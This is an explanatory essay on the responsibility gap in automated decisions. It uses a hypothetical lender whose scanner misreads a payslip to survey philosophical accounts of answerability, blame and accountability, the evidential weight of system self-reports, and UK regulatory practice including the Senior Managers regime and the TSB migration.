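# The responsibility gap in automated decisions: keeping people answerable without relying on what the system says about itself

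## What it means to answer for an automated decision

A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to deserve an answer for a harmful outcome, but no person appears to meet the conditions for being responsible for it. Writers on the ethics of technology use the term mostly for cases involving software that makes or shapes decisions about people. The problem gets worse when the main evidence about a decision is a log or explanation that the software itself produced.

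A hypothetical lender uses a statistical model to decide 20,000 loan applications a month and refuses 4,000 of them. Two credit officers review the refusals over 20 working days, so each officer reviews 100 files a day. One applicant's refusal letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. She thinks the lender has her income wrong, so she telephones. The clerk who answers can see a score, a reason code and a line reading "officer review complete", all put on the screen by the lender's software. Who has to explain the refusal to her, and what can that person consult besides the screen?

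### Being a cause, being answerable, being to blame, being liable

Suppose the applicant earns 2,400 a month and the lender's minimum is 2,000, but a scanning program read her payslip as 1,400 and the officer on duty let the refusal stand. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, beginning with causal responsibility. An actor has this kind of responsibility if it is a cause of the outcome, even if it is not the main one. The paper suggests that a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The misread payslip, the minimum and the officer's inaction were together enough to produce the refusal, and no two of them would have been enough without the third. The scanning program, the manager who chose the minimum and the officer are therefore all causes.

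People call the scanning program responsible in the same way they call the sun responsible for melting candle wax. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, treat the sun's responsibility as a metaphor because the sun cannot explain itself. The program cannot explain itself either, so calling it responsible is also a metaphor. Porter and colleagues likewise hold that AI systems can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents.

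A person is answerable for a decision when others may properly ask her to give and defend the reasons for it, even if she is not at fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who damages a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation and can criticise the driver for leaving without giving one. The explanation might clear the driver completely, for example if a child ran into the road, but the driver still has to answer for the damage. The head of lending might be in the same position. She bought a well-tested scanner and had staff check samples of its output, but this misreading got through. She owes the applicant an explanation of the refusal, although she did nothing wrong herself.

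The philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed blame as requiring both causation and fault, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his analysis to machine learning. An officer who closes her hundred files a day without opening them is at fault. If a glance at the payslip would have exposed the error behind a refusal, her omission also helped cause that refusal, and she is to blame for it. She may be to blame even if no court would make her pay damages and no one ever asks her about it. If the refusal was correct anyway, she is still at fault for not checking, but her carelessness harmed nobody.

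Liability here means a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment, and it can exist without fault. Duff uses the word more widely, to include being open to moral blame. One of his examples of liability without fault is the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without any way of knowing it. A statute could similarly oblige the lender to compensate anyone it refused because of a wrong figure, even if its staff had been careful and nobody was to blame. But the lender could pay without giving the applicant any reason for the refusal, so compensation alone does not provide an answer.

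Duff describes an arrangement between fault and strict liability that fits the lender's case well. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, the prosecution need only prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food. She can then avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Duff calls this strict answerability and thinks it is closer to everyday morality than a rule that makes the accuser prove fault first, because someone who knocks over a vase by pure accident still has to explain. The usual objection is that innocent people should not have to prove their innocence. That objection is strong when the penalty is a criminal conviction, but much weaker when applied to a lender, because the lender holds all the files and the applicant has only one letter.

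### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of moral responsibility there are. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes the three in its title, and his later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, connects each with a capacity. Attributability concerns the character traits a person has and expresses, which others admire or disdain. Answerability concerns the capacity to govern one's conduct by judgements about which reasons are worth acting on. Accountability concerns the ability to regard other people. The manager who chose the minimum income of 2,000 could come under all three. The choice may show that she is timid. It certainly reflects a judgement that avoiding some bad loans is worth turning away some good customers, which she may or may not be able to defend. If she knew that the scanner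 misread payslips and thought complaints too tiresome to follow up, she also failed to give the applicants proper regard.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She discusses two of his examples. In one, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary despite her hints, and she is privately disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought George was merely answerable in the first case but accountable in the second. Smith asks what would follow if Martha lost her temper about the carnations. George would have done nothing new, so she argues that the kind of responsibility he bears would be the same. In her view, the affairs are just a worse failing. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*,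 also doubts the division, arguing that the separate capacities Shoemaker requires for each kind are not well motivated.

Smith seems right about George. But the lender can leave the dispute open, because both sides accept that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement about reasons. Smith's example is the question "Why are you so short?", which can be a request for causes but never for a justification. "Why did you refuse her?" is the same sort of question when put to the lender's model. The reply "Recorded income below 2,000" correctly gives a cause. Only people can be asked to justify the 2,000 minimum, the lender's trust in scanned payslips, or what the model leaves out. An article on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it can take as inputs. If the applicant has a signed contract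 for a better job but the form has no field for it, the person to ask about the omission is whoever designed the form.

### An actor and a forum

Accountability in Shoemaker's sense is a moral relation between people. Institutions need a more concrete definition, and the usual source is Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the government of the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must first tell the forum what it did and why. The forum can then question the actor and finally pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

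The definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. If the lender publishes its refusal rates and a description of its model, it is being transparent, but Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite at most, since no particular body has to examine what the lender publishes. The telephone line does not meet the definition either, because although the applicant can ask questions, the clerk has no obligation beyond the script and nothing happens if the answers are poor. An ombudsman who can require the head of lending to produce the file, question her about it and publish a finding does meet the definition. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others had written "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties. Bad publicity can be enough, as can pressure from another body that acts on the finding.

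Accountability in this sense can fall on someone who neither caused the harm nor deserves blame for it. A head of lending who started a week after the refusal can still be the person who must explain it to the ombudsman. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, notes that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. He also cites a proposal that software itself can be accountable, because its owners can modify or delete it. That cannot work on Bovens's definition, which requires an explanation, because deleting a model does not provide one. Accountability always includes a duty to explain, so anyone who is accountable is also answerable. But someone can be answerable without being accountable if there is no ombudsman, court or regulator to turn to. The applicant may then have every right to ask for reasons and no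 means of getting them.

It also matters which forum a person answers to. Lechterman reports a finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The same could easily happen at the lender, where the head of lending may answer to the board every month for bad debts but never to an applicant or anyone acting for one. Coeckelbergh and Loh distinguish the authority to whom a person is responsible from the addressee, the affected person because of whom they have to answer. When a thief answers to a judge, the owner of the stolen book is the addressee. Likewise, the van buyer is the addressee of any explanation the lender gives, even when the ombudsman demands it.

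### Many hands

In a large organisation, it is hard to identify the person who should answer for a decision, even when no software is involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two standard responses, which assign responsibility either to those at the top of the hierarchy or to the collective. He proposed asking what each official caused and whether they acted willingly, and examining each excuse separately.

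Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, well before machine learning was common in business. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she found it, and all four apply to the lender. No single person at the company that built the scoring software made all the development decisions. Separate groups wrote its parts, some of which were borrowed from elsewhere. The software depends on other systems, such as the scanning program, which have faults of their own. The hardware may also be at fault, for example if the scanner's glass was dirty. Machine learning adds more decisions and more people. Someone decided what the model should predict, someone else chose the past loans to train it on, others picked the version that scored best on their chosen measure, and another company may have trained part of it for a different purpose.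 Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. Andreas Matthias later made a different argument about machines that learn, concerning a loss of control that could arise even if only one person were involved.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, addresses an excuse that both credit officers could use: "If I hadn't passed it, my colleague would have." If it excuses one officer it excuses the other, and then nobody is responsible for passing the file. Thompson asks whether the first officer's act would have been necessary for the outcome if the colleague had not been there to do the same. It would have been, so it counts as a cause. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Any number of people could be responsible for her losing the chance to buy a van, but only one or two may be responsible for the failure to compare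 scanned incomes with payslips in March.

Most organisations could take these methods further than they do, but Thompson concedes that the methods have limits. After a large failure, the blame that individuals deserve can add up to much less than the harm. He therefore recommends appointing overseers in advance whose specific job is to monitor how the organisation works and change it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect that job. He admits it is ironic that this solution involves even more people.

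### What the system reports about itself

Whoever answers to the forum needs evidence, and most of the lender's evidence is self-report, meaning any statement about a system's conduct that the system itself produces. The line "officer review complete" is a status message. The software also writes a log as it runs, recording the time, the score and the version of the model. The reason code in the letter is an explanation. If the lender also uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of several steps by itself, the agent's account of its own actions is a fourth kind of self-report. It might note, for example, that it compared the payslip with the application form and found no discrepancy. A log is a self-report only if the system under review wrote it. If a separate machine keeps a list of each time a file was opened, and the lending software cannot alter that list, it is an independent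 record.

In self-attestation, the system's maker or operator vouches for it without outside checking, as when the lender writes to the ombudsman that an officer reviews every refusal. The ombudsman can question the person who signed the letter, and that person may face consequences for a false statement. But the signer has often just copied the system's status messages, in which case the letter provides no more evidence than the clerk's screen.

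Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people who use AI owe reasons to those affected by their decisions. He also warns that the parties to an incident may have an interest in misrepresenting their part in it, and that no one can attribute responsibility without a record that makes it possible to trace what happened. Both warnings are relevant to the rule that suits the lender's position, which is that a self-report may prompt an inquiry but may not settle one.

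The misread payslip shows why, even apart from the evidence that some self-reports are false. The scanner turned 2,400 into 1,400. The log recorded 1,400, the explanation cited it, and the agent compared 1,400 on the scan with 1,400 on a form that the software had filled in from the scan. These statements all repeat the scanner's error, so their agreement adds no evidence. The applicant's paper payslip is better evidence than all of them combined. The same rule applies to self-reports that count against the lender. A log entry reading "review skipped" is a good reason to ask the officer, who may have read the file on paper.

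A lender with 4,000 refusals a month could work under such a rule, because it applies only once someone has opened an inquiry, and a single outside document may then be enough to close that inquiry. The rule requires that such documents exist and that somebody has the duty to look at them.

Setting that up has a natural order. The lender, or whoever is judging it, first decides whether there is a gap at all, because an ordinary manager may already be answerable. If there is a gap, the next step is to name a person and test whether they had enough control over the refusals to answer for them honestly. Someone handling 100 files a day may not have that much control. The lender then needs to keep a record outside the lending software and protect it from later changes, so that auditors can work from it. Proof comes last, when the applicant and the lender disagree about what happened and someone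 else has to decide.

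## Deciding whether there is a gap, and of what kind

The argument that such gaps exist goes back to Andreas Matthias, a former programmer. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the ordinary rule about machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. Someone who burns down her house with a candle must take responsibility for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the responsibility is its maker's. An operating manual passes control from maker to operator, because it tells her how the machine will respond to what she does. Matthias thought that no manual could do this for a machine that learns, and his argument comes to this:

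1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine cannot control or foresee what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

One of his examples is an office-tower lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, the manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance.

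Matthias traces the loss of control through several styles of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line, whereas someone who trains a neural network gets a large table of numerical weights and can find out what the network has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning after installation, the test results go out of date. In the lender's software, anyone can read the rule that sets the minimum income at 2,000. The scanner that misread 2,400 as 1,400 is probably a neural network, since Matthias mentions character recognition as a task that is very hard to program with explicit rules but almost trivial for networks. His claim about lost control therefore has some force for the misreading but none for the minimum income rule.

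He concluded that society must either give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He said little to defend the third premise and deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together. Two later writers filled in these parts of the argument.

### War crimes and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hits its intended target, and its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged for this bombing and rules out the candidates one at a time.

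The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He agrees that the commanding officer can be held responsible for existing weapons, because she accepts a risk when she sends them out, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. But he thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it. Scrapping the aircraft would not count as punishment, which requires suffering of a kind that other people could pity, or regret having caused if the machine turned out to be innocent.

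Such weapons would resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible themselves. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. He doubts that human approval of each attack would help for long, partly because combat may become too fast for it. A pilot who fires at an icon marked as an enemy also relies on a judgement that a computer made before she saw the screen, much like the credit officer looking at "income 1,400".

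In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher separates the question of who pays for harm from the question of who deserves punishment. He accepts that lawmakers could close a gap in compensation fairly easily, through strict liability or a social insurance fund, but he thinks punishment is harder. He cites psychological experiments suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want to punish in proportion to guilt. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But robots lack the mental capacities for guilt, and their manufacturers and programmers will often have been neither reckless nor grossly negligent. Where the makers do have some connection to the harm, it may run through so many people that each person's share of the blame is far smaller than the harm. People will then want to punish when there is no proper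 target, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

Danaher admits that no guilty person escapes in such a case, but he worries that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied may pick a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that convict nobody. One study he cites found that people blamed a delivery robot less if it explained what it was doing, though the explanation had no bearing on whether it deserved blame. He warns that manufacturers could exploit such reactions to shift blame from themselves to their robots. Few people will want to see anyone imprisoned over a van loan, so the retribution gap matters less to the lender than to an army or a carmaker. The applicant mainly wants the decision corrected and explained.

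### Four gaps at the lender

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias had found only one of at least four gaps. They also point out that software can contribute to a gap without learning or being sophisticated, since large bureaucracies could leave nobody to blame long before they had computers.

They call the gap Matthias found the culpability gap. It arises when someone suffers a wrong and everyone who might be to blame has a good excuse. Suppose the payslip was faint. The supplier had tested the scanner on faint print, the head of lending had staff check a sample every week, and the officer compared the figure with an image in which the 2 looked like a 1. The applicant lost her van even though all three had taken reasonable care.

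A moral accountability gap is a loss of people's ability to explain themselves to others, whether or not anyone is accusing them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque program. Similarly, an officer at the lender might meet a refused applicant at a school gate and want to tell her honestly why he let the refusal stand. If he saw only a score, he has no reasons to give her and may struggle to make sense of his own part in the decision.

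The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe an explanation to a forum, in Bovens's sense of the term. It extends to a private lender when the lender does public work. Suppose a ministry hires the lender to distribute subsidised loans, and a parliamentary committee asks why so few go to rural applicants. The ministry does not know, and the lender says its model is a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute such gaps partly to a shift of discretion from officials who met citizens face to face to programmers and data analysts, many of them in private companies. Matthias now puts some weight on corporate power too, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

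An active responsibility gap can exist before anyone comes to harm. It opens when people do not realise that preventing harm is their duty, or know it but lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. The lender's data team might regard misread payslips as the supplier's problem. A manager who knows better might say nothing because her bonus depends on the cost of each application.

One of these gaps can exist without the other. The lender might find that an officer was plainly to blame for one refusal and still be unable to tell the committee anything useful about rural applicants.

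### Whether the people in charge lack control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the second premise by arguing that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He also takes steps towards showing more generally that superiors can be morally responsible. Similarly, the head of lending can control whether a misread payslip leads to a refusal, even though she cannot control how the scanner reads it. She could have the software text each applicant the income it has recorded and ask for confirmation before any refusal goes out.

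A similar distinction applies to foresight. Suppose the scanner misreads one payslip in a thousand. With 20,000 applications a month, the head of lending can expect about 20 misread payslips, though she cannot say whose they will be. It would be unfair to say she should have known about a particular applicant, but if she does nothing to protect the 20 or so affected each month, she cannot plead that the error took her by surprise. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum does not guarantee against a bad wait. That is true, but it shows only that she could not predict which applicants would be affected.

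A related reply traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. According to Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), this reasoning has led philosophers including Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs to question whether responsibility gaps are possible at all. Ezio Di Nucci offers another version, which *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) illustrates with a hospital where clinicians let software run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. On this view, the clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

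Tracing always leads to a person, because somebody installed the machine, but that person may not be at fault. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it, and the patient dies of cancer. The death traces back to his decision to defer, which was sensible given what he knew. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes the same point about delegation in general, that a person can be blameless in handing over a decision even if the resulting decision is bad. So tracing removes a culpability gap only where the earlier choice was careless, for example if the lender bought the scanner without testing it.

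Other sceptics accept that result but deny that it is a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. Society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technologically feasible and minimised it for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes a standard of reasonable care for AI, when the dispute is about what that standard should be. Their reply is convincing for a new kind of system whose failures nobody has yet catalogued, but less so for a payslip scanner, whose errors the lender can count.

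Few people dispute the third premise, that the machine cannot be responsible, though Tigard and Christian List have both suggested that some responsibility might attach to some machines. List compares them with group agents such as companies. Danaher had already noticed a difficulty with that comparison. After the 2008 financial crisis, fining the banks did not satisfy the public, who wanted individual bankers punished. Holding the scanner responsible is likewise unlikely to satisfy an applicant.

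### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener rejects the first premise, at least for answerability. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything the duty required. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, he would treat the parents with contempt. They are entitled to hear from him how it happened and what care he took.

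When software replaces the driver, engineers have written it, testers have tried it, compliance officers have approved it, designers have decided which warnings the user will see, and the user has chosen to switch it on. Many of these people may have helped cause the accident while having a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible people, and that the hard part is dealing with so many. In the lender's case, the supplier, the head of lending and the officer all qualify as responsible.

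Shoemaker would disagree about the driver, because on his view people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener acknowledges that his argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. Still, it exposes a weakness in Matthias's account. Matthias said that being responsible can mean either owing an explanation or deserving a reaction such as resentment, and he required control for both. The lorry driver's case suggests that control is required for deserving resentment but not for owing an explanation.

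Someone who believes in culpability gaps can accept all of this, because Kiener's driver is answerable but not to blame. Having many answerable people may not help the applicant much either. Kiener says that an adequate answer can be very short, sometimes little more than that the person answering did their best and failed for reasons beyond their control. If the supplier, the head of lending and the officer all tell the applicant that, she still does not know why the lender thought she earned 1,400.

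Tigard argues, in Danaher's summary, that there is no responsibility gap. If responsibility for the harm leads back to a human being, nothing is missing. If it leads to nobody, then nobody is a fitting object of blame, and the demand for a culprit was a mistake. The best reply comes from Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Munch and colleagues adopt. A gap requires that an agent that cannot be responsible performed the act, that no one else is fully responsible for it, and that a normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible. Even if Tigard is right that no one deserves blame for the scanner's error, the lender may still, by replacing its typists with a scanner, have removed a person who would have been responsible for typing 1,400.

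Comparing the system with a person can also show that there is no gap. If the payslip was so faint that a careful typist would have misread it too, the error was the kind of accident that happened before scanners existed, and there was no culpability gap.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), explain why the two sides often misunderstand each other. Some philosophers think that facts about a person, such as how much control she had, determine whether she is responsible, and that other people's reactions at best reflect those facts. Others think that whether she is responsible depends first on the practice of holding people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found believers in gaps only in the first group. They also doubt that making a system transparent and tracing every cause would be enough to settle the dispute. They are right about the philosophical dispute,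 but many complaints to a lender depend on a much simpler fact, such as whether an officer opened a file.

### Reasons to want a gap

Munch and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap can be a reason to choose an AI system, whereas most of these writers assume that a gap is bad. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If it chooses officials, some of them will be responsible for wrongly denying people money. That is bad for the officials, who may face sanctions and guilt, and Munch and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. If your daughter had been in a fight that one of the two girls wrongfully started, you would hope it was not her, even if nobody would ever find out who it was. So the government has some reason to choose the AI system, although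 they allow that other reasons may outweigh it and that most real gaps may be best avoided.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal accuracy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent errors, so a system that starts out as accurate as the officials may not stay that way. The interests at the lender also look unbalanced, since a gap would spare two officers some guilt while 4,000 people a month receive refusals. Munch and colleagues themselves list redress, explanations for victims and the prevention of future mistakes among the reasons for wanting to know who is responsible. The officers could still be required to answer questions even if they were spared blame.

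Danaher's narrower case for gaps covers only tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and a person must do some wrong whatever she decides. His examples include doctors who have too few ventilators for their patients. A machine can make such a choice without distress, and Danaher thinks this can relieve people of a burden, provided nobody then insists on passing the responsibility back to them.

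One objection to Danaher is that a lottery would also spare people the choice. He replies that a lottery cannot weigh the many considerations involved in, say, dividing a budget among hospitals. Di Nucci objects that managers who delegate such a decision remain fully responsible for the result. Danaher replies that Di Nucci assumes people should bear responsibility for tragic outcomes. A more practical worry is that companies will use machines to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. Alan Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of this, because it denied responsibility for past antisemitic advertising by pointing to the complexity of its algorithms. Danaher answers that organisations should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

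That answer keeps somebody answerable for the decision to delegate, which limits the remaining gap. It also excludes most of what a lender does, because tasks such as reading a payslip are not tragic, though choosing between two deserving applicants when there is money for only one might be.

### Testing a particular claim

When someone claims that a harm falls into a responsibility gap, the first step is to find out what is missing, which may be a person to blame, a person who can explain, an explanation that a public body can examine, or anyone working to prevent the next case. The second step is to ask whether a human doing the machine's job would have been responsible. If so, something about the system or the organisation must explain the difference, and Matthias's premise about lost control is only one possibility. The last step is to ask what would change the answer. The table applies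 these steps to the lender.

| Complaint | Gap alleged | What creates it | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say whether the officer looked at the payslip | Culpability | Doubt about who had control, because the only evidence is the software's status line | Better evidence, such as a list of file openings that the software cannot alter |
| Staff cannot tell an applicant why the minimum is 2,000 | Moral accountability | Nobody has the job of knowing the reasons | A better assignment of duties |
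| The ministry cannot explain the model to the committee | Public accountability | A contract that leaves the explanation with a private firm | New duties in the contract, then evidence about the model |
| Some 20 misreadings a month continue, and each team thinks another is handling them | Active responsibility | Unclear duties, since the errors are foreseeable | A better assignment of duties |
| A new kind of scanner fault, which no reasonable test would have revealed, causes a refusal | Culpability | A real lack of control and foresight | Neither |

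Only the first and last rows depend on Matthias's premise about control. In the first, better evidence might show who is to blame, or it might show that the officer looked carefully and confirm that nobody is. Assigning duties now cannot make anyone blameworthy for an earlier refusal, but it can settle who must explain that refusal.

A lender will be most tempted to claim that the last row applies, because that row excuses everybody. The lender should have to support this claim by producing its test results from before the refusal and showing that a careful typist would have got the figure right. It would still owe the applicant an explanation and a fresh decision.

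## Naming the person who must answer

Nobody at the lender can explain the 2,000 minimum, and each team thinks another is dealing with misread payslips. Both problems come from unclear duties, and to fix them the lender has to decide who takes those duties on. For the applicant whose income the scanner misread, the candidates are the credit officer who approved the refusal, the head of lending, the lender as a company, the software's supplier, and the software itself.

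### Five candidates

The credit officer is the easiest to find, because her name is on the file. She may also be the only person who looked at this applicant's payslip, and so the only one who can say what the image showed. But she did not choose the minimum income or the scanner, and she cannot change either after a complaint. If the lender made her answer for the whole refusal, she could easily become a scapegoat for her managers.

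The head of lending probably never saw the file, but she bought the scanner, and she can lower the minimum, hire a third officer or suspend automatic refusals. She can also order the officer to explain what happened, and she can then tell the applicant, whereas the officer cannot make her explain anything. The main argument against choosing her is that she will have to answer for what other people did, sometimes before she took the job.

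The company is the obvious choice for liability because it has the money to compensate the applicant and will still exist after the head of lending has left. It is less useful as a source of answers, because it can explain itself only through a person, and if it has not chosen that person in advance, the applicant will end up talking to the clerk. Making everyone at the lender answerable also gives no particular employee a reason to check payslips.

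The supplier knows how it tested the scanner and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The applicant may also have a claim against the supplier under product liability law. But the supplier did not decide that a single scanned figure was enough to refuse a loan, so it could not tell her why she was refused, only how the scanner produced the figure of 1,400. The supplier is better placed to answer the lender's questions than the applicant's, and the lender can require it to do so in their contract.

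Holding the machine itself liable once had official support. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to deal with damage by robots. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and pay damages. Similarly, a robot with its own insured fund could compensate an injured person without anyone having to work out which engineer was careless.

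The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, opposed the proposal in 2017, warning that makers and users would take less care if the robot bore the liability. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They thought it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots can do, and they rejected the comparison with companies because people represent and direct a company. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind, and its resolution on liability for AI stated that such systems did not need legal personality.

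The useful part of the proposal was the insured fund, but a lender can take out insurance in its own name. Giving a scanner its own money would not enable it to tell the applicant why the minimum is 2,000. It is therefore best for the company to pay and the head of lending to answer for the decision. The officers and the supplier should be required to give her the facts. Whether this is fair to her depends on what she risks by accepting.

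### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. They agreed with him that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but thought he had overlooked the possibility that someone could volunteer. A person of high enough standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does, even if only that agreement connects her to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility and describe it as an exchange, in which she gains the prestige of the office and gives up some of her freedom without being able to predict what will happen.

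The obvious objection is that this punishes people who are not at fault. Suppose the head of lending signs an agreement to answer for whatever the system does, and the scanner then develops a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. If the lender dismisses her, it punishes someone who took every precaution. Champagne and Tonkens can reply that she consented, which does count for something. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan cannot complain when the bank asks her for the money, but he is still the one who missed the payments. Similarly, the head of lending's signature can make her owe compensation, but it cannot make her careless. Her consent may also count for little if the lender promotes only people who sign.

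Another defence of the blank cheque is that commanders who expect punishment for any disaster will be slow to use a badly tested weapon. They probably will, but punishing only those who fail to test their weapons would give commanders much the same incentive and spare the careful ones.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by saying that they are, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it. In his view they can do this even after the harm has occurred, so a new head of lending could choose to answer for her predecessor's loan refusals. He rejects the idea that someone should accept liability to blame and punishment in advance.

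This avoids most of the charge, because having to explain something is not a punishment. It can still be a heavy burden, since months of hearings may damage her career even if they clear her. Her answer may also be empty. To deal with both problems, the arrangement needs a forum that can test her answer and a standard for deciding when she deserves a penalty, both of which exist in British financial regulation.

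### The UK Senior Managers regime

The Senior Managers regime began in March 2016 as a response to the financial crisis. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she is in charge of. Banks and larger firms must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how all the managers' duties and reporting lines fit together. Someone who compares the statements with the map can spot an activity that nobody has taken on, such as checking scanned payslips.

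If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against the manager in charge of the relevant activity, but only if it proves that she failed to take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had originally put the burden of proof on senior bankers, who would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that their steps were reasonable. Their position would have been similar to the shopkeeper's under the Food Safety Act. The government abandoned that rule in 2015, before it came into force, and Parliament put the burden on the regulator the next year.

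A penalty could end a manager's career, so it is fairer to require her to explain herself whenever something goes wrong and to require the regulator to prove its case before it punishes her. The reversed burden of proof did have some merit, because a manager knows better than any regulator what she did.

### The TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, were to build and run the new system with help from outside suppliers. TSB moved most of its business over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the trouble affected all 550 branches. Some problems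 lasted for months.

In its *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. The number of companies involved could have made it hard to identify who was responsible, but Abarca's statement of responsibilities gave him the job of designing and managing the migration. He was also in charge of the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

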